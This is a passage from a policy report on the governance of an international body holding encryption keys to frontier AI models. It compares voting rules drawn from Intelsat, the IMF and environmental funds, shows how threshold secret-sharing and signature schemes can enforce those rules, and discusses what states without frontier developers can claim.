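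Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could take them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 points, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points. On those decisions, a united Europe could delay the United States for 60 days but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with it.

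The agreement also protected the American majority from newcomers. States that joined later could hold at most a combined 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The US share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61%, or 50.6%. According to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously in practice, though they knew the US would hold a majority if a decision went to a vote.

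The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It required a conference on permanent arrangements, and both sides expected those arrangements to favour Europe more as its technology caught up. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Under its Article IX, reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any votes above that limit equally.

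A question of substance could pass in two ways. It needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a proposal from passing the first way by itself, but it needed three other governors to prevent one from passing the second way. A key-holding body could use the same rule to let a frontier state block most decisions, but not block one alone when nearly all the other members supported it.

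The United States agreed to all this, although it could have refused and kept its majority. The permanent agreement needed approval from two thirds of the states in the interim one, and those states had to hold two thirds of the quotas, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). The United States held more than half the quotas, and the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect. Forethought argues that the United States agreed because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had already made them. Forethought also warns that a country which expects its lead in AI to grow may be less willing to give up a majority this way.

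### Voting in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains the most detailed voting plan for an AI body modelled on Intelsat. MacAskill calls the note closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, says he doesn't plan to pursue the research further, and expects many of the details to be wrong. But it is one of the few proposals with numbers that readers can check.

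The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. It would hire one or more companies to do the work, and its members would stop training frontier models elsewhere. Its board would therefore decide much more than the board of a key-holding body, but it would also decide when to deploy models and release their weights.

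Votes would follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models | 10%, reserved | Not spelled out |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

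Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with at least 52% of the vote, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on how the AI behaves, deploying a model, releasing weights, excluding an applicant and amending the treaty. No decision could pass without the United States.

The nine founders would have 67% between them, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a major decision, so almost any founder could block one that no other country supported. How strongly this would check the United States depends on how the board counts equity that carries no votes, which MacAskill doesn't specify. The table assumes that the reserved 10% carries votes.

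| Who holds the 23% for sale | Equity counted | US share | What the US needs from others for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only companies | Equity with votes (77 points) | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Nobody, or only companies | All equity (100 points) | 52% | 14.7 of the other 25 points |
| Only countries | All equity (100 points) | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |

In the first row, the United States could release a model's weights without anyone's agreement. Other countries could bring the United States back below two thirds by buying only slightly more than 1% of the equity. But excluding an applicant is also a major decision, so the United States could keep buyers out, or amend the treaty, while it still had the votes to do so alone.

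Another rule would then restrain the United States, because two thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. It would need the support of five other founders, and any four of the other eight could stop it. Two thirds of the founders would also have to agree before anyone could decrypt the project's model weights. The founders' rule is in the note's summary and table of reasons, but it is missing from the draft treaty in the appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, but anyone who copied the draft would lose the main limit on American power.

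MacAskill's main reason for an American majority is feasibility. The United States already dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is American control without one. Deciding most matters by simple majority is also faster. The nine founding members have roughly 9% of the world's people. MacAskill admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

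He doesn't propose China as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse, but he would encourage China to buy in later. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier. Even if China bought all 23%, it could not block a major decision alone, and it would have no say in the count of founders. It is hard to see why Beijing would stop training its own frontier models on those terms. Washington's rejection of global control suggests that it might refuse the terms too.

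MacAskill also copies Intelsat's interim stage, with permanent arrangements due within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This seems too late. Intelsat's members renegotiated while satellites were still becoming routine, but the most important decisions about AGI could come in its first few months, when the United States would still have its majority.

### Choosing what the votes measure

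Weighting votes by money makes sense at the IMF because the Fund lends out what its members pay in. A body that holds AI model keys would need far less money. If its votes depended on dues, a rich government could acquire a large share of them for a very small part of its budget, even if it had no stake in AI.

Votes need not be proportional to money invested. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that governments and individuals around the world buy shares in AGI companies. In its illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000, and one country could own perhaps 20% at most. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and the public held the rest, with one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

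Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, though he argues that they would probably have even less if the United States ran the project alone. This is a fair way to compare options for building AGI, but a weaker defence of a body that would decide whether those people's governments may use a model at all.

Weighting votes by population would put China and India far ahead of the United States. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, while China and India together have about 35%, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. A compromise might average each country's shares of world population and world economic output. With Bostrom's figure of 26% for the American share of output, the United States would get about 15% of the votes and China about 17%. The United States would be unlikely to accept a formula that gave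 China more votes.

Votes could instead depend on the capability of the models that a state's developers had placed under the body's locks, the measure suggested earlier for filling board seats. Whatever the measure, the members shouldn't have to vote on each change in the shares. Intelsat's later shares changed with each member's use of the satellites, while changes to the IMF's shares need the agreement of governments that would lose by them.

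Smaller states also need protection against a slow loss of influence. Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus votes based on its quota. Basic votes made up about 11% of all votes in 1945 but only about 2% by the early 2000s, because quotas grew and each member's basic votes did not. The members later fixed basic votes at about 5.5% of the total. The authority's charter could set the votes shared equally among members as a percentage of the total from the start.

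### Requiring two majorities

A double majority requires a decision to win two separate counts, so the countries with the most money and the countries with the most seats can't outvote each other. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, generally needs votes from at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking group must include at least four states, so three large countries can't stop a law by themselves.

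Three environmental and resource bodies have rules closer to what a key-holding body would need:

- The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in developing countries. It began in 1991 as a pilot scheme at the World Bank, and developing countries objected to the donors' control over it. Since 1994, a formal vote has needed 60% of the participating countries and countries that gave 60% of the money.
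- The Montreal Protocol's fund helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones. If consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group.
- The International Seabed Authority licenses mining in international waters. Its 36-member council includes four large consumers of the minerals, four large investors in seabed mining and four large exporters, and each of these groups forms a "chamber". The developing countries among the remaining members form a fourth. Most contested decisions need two thirds of the council, and a majority of any one chamber can block them.

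The Facility's council and the Montreal fund's committee appear to have made all their decisions by consensus, so there is little evidence of how their voting rules work in a contested vote. The rules still affect bargaining, since a country that knows it could lose a vote has more reason to compromise.

The small difference in wording between the Montreal and seabed rules would matter a great deal to a key-holding body. If the two frontier states formed their own group, the Montreal rule would require a majority of that group, meaning both states, to vote in favour, so each would have a veto. Under the seabed rule, a decision would fail only if a majority of the group voted against it, so the two states could block it only together.

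The seabed council has a different rule for mining plans that its technical commission recommends. It can reject one only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber, and if it doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan is approved. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore save a plan that every other country opposes. This would be a bad rule for approving a model's first release, because a release is hard to undo.

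Dividing a council into voting chambers does not guarantee that powerful states will join. Governments rewrote the seabed mining rules in 1994, largely to satisfy the United States and other industrialised countries, and reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and since 2025 it has moved to license seabed mining under its own law.

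### One release decision under four rules

To compare these rules, suppose that the nine-member board used earlier receives an application from a developer in A. A and B are the frontier states, and the members' shares of the money are as follows:

| Member | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 38% | 26% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The model stays locked unless the board approves its release. The board could use any of four rules:

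- Veto: six of the nine members, including both A and B.
- Equity weights: members with two thirds of the money.
- One state, one vote: any six members.
- Double majority: 60% of the members, which means six of the nine, and 60% of the money.

| Rule | B, H and I oppose | Only A, B and C are in favour | B, C and D oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Equity weights | Released, with 71% | Released, with 74% | Locked, with 56% |
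| One state, one vote | Released, with six votes | Locked, with three votes | Released, with six votes |
| Double majority | Released | Locked, too few members | Locked, too little money |

Equity weights let three rich members release a model that six others think is dangerous. With one vote per state, the seven smaller members can release a frontier state's model against the wishes of both A and B, a decision the body would struggle to enforce. The double majority prevents both outcomes.

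The next table shows who could block a release, how many of the 512 possible vote splits would approve one, and how often A or B would cast the deciding vote if the other members voted at random.

| Rule | Who can block | Splits that approve | A decides | B decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | A alone; B alone; any four members | 64 | 25% | 25% |
| Equity weights | A alone; B with C or D; C to I together | 138 | 54% | 44% |
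| One state, one vote | Any four members | 130 | 22% | 22% |
| Double majority | Any four members; A with any of B to G; B with C and one of D, E or F | 93 | 34% | 16% |

Real governments don't vote at random, but the figures show which state would resist which rule. A would have the deciding vote more often under the double majority than with a veto, though it could no longer block a release alone. B would have the deciding vote less often and would also lose the power to block a release alone. If A is the United States and B is China, China would have good reason to insist on an explicit veto.

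Raising the money threshold from 60% to 75% would remove the objection. A and B could then each block a release alone, and the same 64 splits would pass as under the veto rule. The charter would not have to name either country, and B would lose its veto if its share fell to 25% or below. At most three members could have a veto this way, because four shares above 25% would total more than 100%. The board must not be able to change the threshold on its own, or a declining frontier state could press for a higher one, as the IMF's move from 80% to 85% suggests.

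## Building the voting rule into the key shares

A body that holds model keys has two voting rules, even if its charter states only one. The legal rule sets which votes are enough to release a model. The mathematical rule, which engineers fix when they split the key, sets which shares are enough to use it. If the two rules differ, a group may be able to unlock a model without a lawful vote, or the board may approve a release that the members who voted for it can't carry out.

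The nine-member board's charter requires six votes and gives both frontier states a veto. An engineer might reasonably split the key so that any six members can open a model, but 49 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out at least one of the states with a veto.

### How a key is split

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve whose equation has powers of x up to x⁵. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) turned this fact into the standard way of splitting a key.

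Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to rebuild it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. The three custodians get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. All the arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 11, so the heights 10, 13 and 16 become 10, 2 and 5.

- Custodians 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on the 11-hour clock.
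- They go back one step from custodian 1's share: 10 − 3 = 7, the key.

Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because for each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would give a share of 10. All eleven keys therefore remain equally likely. A real scheme works the same way with a clock larger than the largest possible key, and a 6-of-9 scheme uses five random numbers instead of one.

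Padlocks can enforce the same kind of rule, but inconveniently. Shamir cites a puzzle in which a cabinet should open only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. Enforcing that rule takes 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

The basic scheme assumes that custodians hand in their real shares. If custodian 1 hands in 4 instead of 10, the calculation gives 6, which is the wrong key. But custodian 1 has seen custodian 2's real share and can work out the true key in private. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) reviews schemes that guard against this. One extra share is usually enough to confirm that the result is correct, and some schemes also identify who cheated.

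The other weak point is the machine that does the sum, since it ends up holding the whole key. Threshold decryption avoids this, because each custodian uses a share to do part of the decryption and never hands the share over. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this on a medical statistics problem, with results that match the unencrypted calculation almost exactly. Its version needs every site to take part, so a single absence would stop decryption. A key-holding body would want a version that tolerates absences, and could use it to protect a master key that encrypts each model's key. Opening one model would then expose only that model's key.

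### Vetoes and weights in the shares

Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, and he was thinking of treaties. His example is an action that needs two members of a Russian team and two of an American one. An ordinary 4-of-n split would let four Russians act alone. In what he calls a compartmented scheme, extra people from one team cannot replace the required members of the other.

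The Security Council's rule has the same form, requiring all five permanent members and any four of the ten elected ones. One way to build it is to write the key as the sum of two numbers, the first chosen at random. In the toy example, the key 7 could be written as 5 + 2. The engineers split the 5 so that only all five permanent members together can rebuild it, and split the 2 so that any four elected members can. Someone who has only one of the two numbers learns nothing about the key from it.

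The smallest groups that can open the key have nine members each. There are 210 such groups, one for each way of choosing four of the ten elected members. The table compares four ways of splitting the key.

| How the engineers split the key | Shares per permanent member | Shares per elected member | Smallest groups that can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 9 of 15 | 1 | 1 | 5,005, of which 4,795 break the Council's rule |
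| In two parts, as above | 1 | 1 | The correct 210 |
| Weighted, 39 of 45 shares | 7 | 1 | The correct 210 |
| Separately for every group | 210 | 84 | The correct 210 |

The weighted version follows Shamir's suggestion. In his example, a company cheque needs three shares, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each executive one. Simmons objects that this makes the most important people guard the most secret material. Seven shares are manageable, but weighting the nine-member board by money would take 100 shares, 38 of them for A, and every change in the members' contributions would require a new set. A double majority is no harder to build. The engineers split the key in two, then share one part equally among the members and the other in proportion to their contributions.

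Cryptographers can design key shares to enforce almost any list of authorised groups, although some lists require certain members to hold more than one share's worth of material. Cryptography can't determine which list is right. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, still treats who should take part in governing AI training, and with how much power, as unresolved.

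Some parts of a voting rule can't be built into key shares. The Security Council can act when a permanent member abstains or stays away, as it did in 1950, but with these shares the model stays locked if a permanent member is absent, just as if it had voted no. The charter could require an abstaining state's custodian to take part anyway, but the state could still keep its custodian at home and block the model without having to defend a veto in public.

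A veto built into key shares can also be permanent. A state can reverse a vote against a release, but if it destroys its share, the model may be unrecoverable. Each state with a veto could split its share among, say, three of its officials, any two of whom could act. That protects against an accident or the death of one official, but not against a government that wants the model gone, so the body would need a backup that no single state can reach.

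Shares also can't release a model by default, because they keep it locked until enough people act. A rule such as "released unless the board objects" therefore needs someone who can already open the model when the deadline passes. Staying locked by default suits first releases, which should require a decision, but it makes pre-approved emergency releases awkward. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* offers a partial solution, using the example of a missile battery whose twelve officers receive their shares in peacetime. Even all twelve shares together are useless until headquarters sends one more piece of information, after which any two officers can launch. A key-holding body could distribute emergency shares the same way and leave the last piece with the duty officer. Once the duty officer had sent that piece, the body would have to change the key to take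 back the power to open the model, even if nobody had used it.

### Six founders without the United States

The "Intelsat for AGI" plan is the most specific proposal so far for sharing control of model weights among states, but its voting rule doesn't match its rule for decrypting the weights. In Forethought's note, each of the nine founding countries holds part of the key, and six of them (two thirds) must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to do this.

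Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, which is impossible without the United States because it holds 52% of the equity. Those 28 groups, each holding less than 15% of the equity, could therefore decrypt the weights when no lawful vote to do so could have passed. This is an inference from MacAskill's figures. He doesn't mention it and may not have compared the two rules.

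The 56 groups that include the United States don't automatically have the votes either. If the other eight founders split their 15% equally and other countries hold the rest of the equity, the United States and five other founders have about 61% of the votes. The appendix's draft treaty doesn't count founders, so under it the United States and a country that had bought the 23% on sale could approve a release with 75% of the votes but hold only one of the six key shares they needed.

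In a crisis, the rule built into the shares would determine who could decrypt the weights. MacAskill wants the weights encrypted in case the United States takes over the data centres once AGI exists. With only one share, it could not decrypt the stored weights, whatever its equity entitled it to. But six allies who feared a takeover could combine their shares first. They would probably have somewhere to run the model, since half of the project's computing power would be in their countries or those of the other founders. A tribunal might later rule that they had broken the treaty, but by then they would have had the model for months.

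There is a case for letting them do this, since otherwise an American government that left could make the files unreadable for everyone else. But the founders should choose it deliberately. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept kill switches that every founder could use, and it would probably like this even less. If the founders want the shares to respect the American veto, they can give one part of the key to the United States and split the other part 5 of 8 among the rest. Only the 56 groups that include the United States could then rebuild the key, and the custodians would still have to check that the vote had passed.

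### Who can see which custodians took part

A rebuilt key is the same number whichever six custodians supplied the shares, so plain secret sharing leaves no evidence of who took part. Digital signatures can provide that evidence. In the version where a chip holds the key and acts only after enough parties approve, the custodians approve by signing, and the type of signature determines what an auditor can find out later.

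A group can produce a threshold signature only if enough of its members take part. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) starts from two existing types. An accountable signature identifies every signer, and no group of signers can frame another. The simplest version is a bundle of ordinary signatures, which is common in Bitcoin. A private signature proves only that enough members signed, and hides who they were and how many were needed.

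Accountable signatures let auditors see who signed, so they know whom to question about a release that the board never approved. Anyone else who can read the signatures, including a government that ordered its custodian to refuse, or one looking for six people to threaten, can see this too. Private signatures protect custodians much as a secret ballot protects voters, since nobody can check whether a bribed or frightened custodian did as told. But they also protect six custodians who open a model illegally.

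The privacy of the signatures also depends on the share structure. With a 6-of-9 split, a private signature could have come from any of 84 groups. But if the scheme requires the American custodian's approval, every valid signature proves that this custodian signed, whatever cryptography is used.

Boneh and Komlo combine the two types. The custodians produce an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a mathematical proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature. A chip can check the proof without learning who signed. Only someone with a separate tracing key can decrypt the signature and see the signers. Boneh and Komlo expect groups of fewer than about twenty signers, which would suit a board's custodians.

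Whoever holds the tracing key could misuse it. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises the original design for not restricting tracing, and adds hidden witnesses to it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object that the original design relies on the honesty of both the tracer and the "combiner", which assembles the custodians' signatures and so knows who signed. Boneh and Komlo do allow several parties to share the tracing key. If the three-member audit panel suggested earlier shared it, any two auditors could trace a signature together, so neither Washington nor Beijing could expose a custodian alone or stop the other two auditors from investigating one.

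### What shares cannot undo

Once someone has decrypted the weights and copied them on an ordinary machine, the board cannot recall those copies, even by a unanimous vote. Destroying every key share and encrypted file would not affect them.

The board keeps some control if the weights are readable only inside hardware that it can lock. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a small example from August 2026, when AVERI, an evaluator outside Google, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The encrypted weights and test questions entered a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer, only after both sides had approved the code. The enclave belonged to Google, which was acceptable because Google had agreed to the test, but a key-holding body would need enclaves that are secure even against their owner.

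Such hardware can make approvals expire automatically. Ansari describes a design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. In the formal model of *Resourced Authority* (2026), an approval gives an AI agent a fixed budget of computation through a signed hardware licence, and supporters and opponents commit resources to authorising or halting the agent. Once the agent used up its budget, it would stop unless the board approved more.

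### Checking a charter against its key scheme

Lawyers and engineers should do this together before anyone signs, using a worthless test key.

1. List every smallest group that can lawfully release a model, and every smallest group whose shares can open one. If a group is on only one list, change one of the rules or have the charter say why.
2. List the groups that can keep a model locked by withholding their shares, and find out what happens if they destroy them.
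3. Write down what a custodian does when their state abstains, is absent or has been suspended. A suspended member's share still works until the body replaces it.
4. Mark the decisions that shares can't enforce, such as suspensions, deadlines and releases by default, and name the licence or official that will enforce each one.
5. Find out whether any one machine or person ever holds a whole key, and who controls it.
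6. Hand in a false share during the test. The custodians should be able to tell that something is wrong and, ideally, who did it.
7. Decide who can learn which custodians signed, and how many auditors it takes to trace them.
8. Recalculate the threshold whenever the membership changes. Shamir's method makes it easy to add a tenth share to a 6-of-9 scheme, but six is no longer two thirds of the members, and blocking a release now takes five of them instead of four.
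9. Re-issue all the shares when a custodian leaves. The engineers can draw a new curve through the same key, so that old shares don't combine with new ones. Re-encrypting the model under a new key, the remedy for former custodians who kept their shares, works only if the body also destroys the old encrypted copies, and nobody can prove that the last one is gone.

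## Answering to states without frontier developers

Votes and key shares divide power only among the states that have a seat. About 190 countries have no frontier developers, and they would compete for seven places on the nine-member board considered so far. Some of them are rich, but the most capable models used in Germany and Singapore, as in Kenya and Barbados, belong to foreign companies. Deciding what the authority owes these states is the hardest test of Grant and Keohane's participation model, under which power-holders answer to the people their decisions affect.

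### Why they claim a say

States without frontier developers still bear the risks of frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If the authority released a model that made cyberattacks easier, criminals could use it to attack a power grid in any country, and poorer countries generally have fewer engineers to repair the damage.

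States without frontier developers also depend on access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10%.

States without frontier developers have reason to want fewer model releases because they are exposed to the risks, but also reason to want more because they depend on other countries for access. Many governments seem to feel the dependence more strongly. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. An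 authority that only kept dangerous models locked would disappoint many governments.

Opponents reply that those who build and pay for frontier models should decide. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that when the General Assembly approved the panel in February, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". MacAskill expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, on current trends. A government that has spent nothing on a model loses nothing when its release is late, so it may object too easily.

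Paying for a model is a good reason to control its price and collect the profits, but a much weaker reason to decide how much risk people in other countries should run. The practical argument for giving frontier states more say is stronger, because one that dislikes the terms can leave and take its models with it.

Some states without frontier developers could also penalize others for leaving. In his note on an "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill lists threats that other countries might use to get into an American project. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, forbid their citizens to work on it, or close their markets to its products. At a UN summit in November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. But only a few countries make the chips or the machines,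 and they are mostly well off. If bargaining power sets the terms, the states most exposed to a bad release will get the least favorable ones.

### What they have asked for

The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, and China set out their position in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", equitable access and robust capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

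A second group formed on 21 September 2026 around *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the countries. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list at launch.

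The signatories want developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and every region to have the expertise to evaluate models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes their request that UN members "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a system crosses an agreed capability threshold.

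That last function is close to a right to be told but falls well short of a vote on release. The call has no legal force and sets no thresholds. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN framework, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN label.

In November the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he wanted credible, independent oversight to support it. He also proposed a global capacity-building fund. dpa-AFX quotes his warning that power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He leaves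 office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the proposal.

The Russian-drafted resolution that a General Assembly committee approved the next day, by 79 votes to 57, covers some of the same grievances. It opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing nations, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Brazil, China, Egypt and India voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026), which cites the TASS news agency. Russian reports give 42 abstentions and the UN gives 47. The UN figure fits the turnout better because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same number that, by EconoTimes's figures, voted on a text about sand and dust storms in that batch.

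Norway, Canada and Australia had backed the September call but voted against the Russian text. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, so the 57 votes against don't measure opposition to a wider say in AI. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue, a complaint that is more useful to a charter's drafters than most of the speeches.

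China offers these states its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later in Shanghai, its tentative headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation, a role that would not give it control over anyone's models, including China's.

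The voting rule matters more than the number of signatories. If the organisation works by consensus, China can block anything its partners propose. If each state has one vote, the others could formally outvote China, but they would probably still depend on it, as host, for money and technology. A state comparing the organisation with a key-holding body should ask whether the smaller members of either could ever make the largest one act against its wishes.

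The United States has a rival network, Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. Membership gives a government a more sympathetic hearing from American officials, but no rights over the release of a model.

### Europe loses access for 19 days

Europe saw last summer that a sympathetic hearing may not secure lasting access to a frontier model. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes the case of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened access to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to NATO. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July, and Hatz and Andersson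 Lipcsey say that the stated reason for it had proved overstated.

The affected organisations were allies that wanted to find the security flaws in their own software before an attacker did. No European government had a vote on the order or a right to be notified of it.

A key-holding body wouldn't automatically have helped. If Europeans use a model hosted on servers in the United States, the American government can order the company to cut them off even if an international board has approved the release. Protection against such an order would require an encrypted copy of the weights outside the United States, on chips that the body could unlock there. The American government would find that much harder to accept than a board with foreign members.

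Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even reliable access to frontier models would give Europe no influence over how developers train and test them. They want mid-sized economies to pool money, chips and researchers and build frontier models themselves. They concede that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and that nobody has demonstrated newer methods of training across distant data centres at the largest scale. If the partnership succeeded, its members would become frontier states and would have to decide whether to put their own model under the authority's locks.

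### Five ways to give them something

A state without frontier developers can suffer from a model release it had no part in, or from losing a model it relies on. Few instruments address both harms.

| Instrument | Protection against a harmful release | Protection against being cut off | How a state could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected seat | One vote, for a limited term | Little, because a frontier state can veto a release | The term ends |
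| Group seat | A permanent share in one vote | Little, for the same reason | The group's representative ignores it |
| Right to be told and to ask for a delay | Time to prepare | None | The board declares an emergency |
| Share of the benefits | Money, but no say in the release | None | The members decide that it has broken the terms |
| Guaranteed access | Use of the model for defence | Strong, if a copy is stored abroad | Another state seizes the hardware, or the model goes out of date |

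Elected seats are the most familiar option but are worth the least to most states. If the 191 UN members other than the United States and China took turns in seven seats with two-year terms, each would serve about once every 55 years. Doubling the seats would shorten that to about 27 years, still far too long for a technology whose rules may need rewriting every few months.

Group representation gives every state a voice at all times by assigning each seat to a fixed set of countries, which choose one representative. The IMF works this way. Some 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa share three of the 25 seats on its executive board, and had only two until November 2024. A director who represents a group must cast all its votes together, so a country that disagrees with its neighbours has its votes cast against its own position. A charter could instead let the representative split the group's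 vote or record a dissent. With seven group seats on the nine-member board, any four groups could stop a release, but they could not unlock a model that either frontier state wanted to keep locked.

### Being told, and asking for time

A frontier state gives up much less by granting other states a right to notice and delay than by granting them a vote, and international law has a reasonable model for such a right. Under the UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, a state that plans a dam or canal likely to do significant harm downstream must notify the states there and give them six months to reply. If one of them objects, it can ask the builder to hold off for another six months while they negotiate. After that, the builder may go ahead, subject to its other duties. In urgent cases, it can start at once to protect public health or safety. China, which is upstream of many of its neighbours,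 voted against the convention.

Under EU law, a member state must notify the European Commission of a draft technical regulation and normally wait three months before adopting it. An objection from another member can lengthen the wait. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that a regulation adopted without notice cannot be enforced against individuals. An equivalent rule for model keys would forbid custodians to use their key shares until the notice period has ended. States' right to notice would then not depend on complaints made afterwards.

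The notice could contain the summary of test results that the register would publish anyway, with more detail for cleared representatives. A state could use 30 days to patch its networks, warn its hospitals or ask for help. One group of states could then request 30 more days, giving written reasons. All the groups would have to share that single extension, because seven groups using separate extensions one after another could delay a model for 210 days.

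A notice is useful only to a government that has someone who can understand it, so the body should pay for a small technical staff for each group. This is Zambia's point about money, and the staff would cost very little compared with the models.

The oversight of the SWIFT payment network is a warning against giving outside states little more than information. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions. The Group of Ten central banks oversee it, with Belgium's in the lead. Other governments complained that they relied on the network but had no part in supervising it, and in 2012 the overseers set up a wider forum. There, ten more central banks, including those of China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, could hear about the oversight and comment on its priorities.

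The forum doesn't decide who may use the network. When the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022, the Russian central bank's membership in the forum gave it no way to object. Other members understandably took note, even if the sanctions were entirely justified. Russia and China had already built their own messaging systems, partly because they feared being disconnected.

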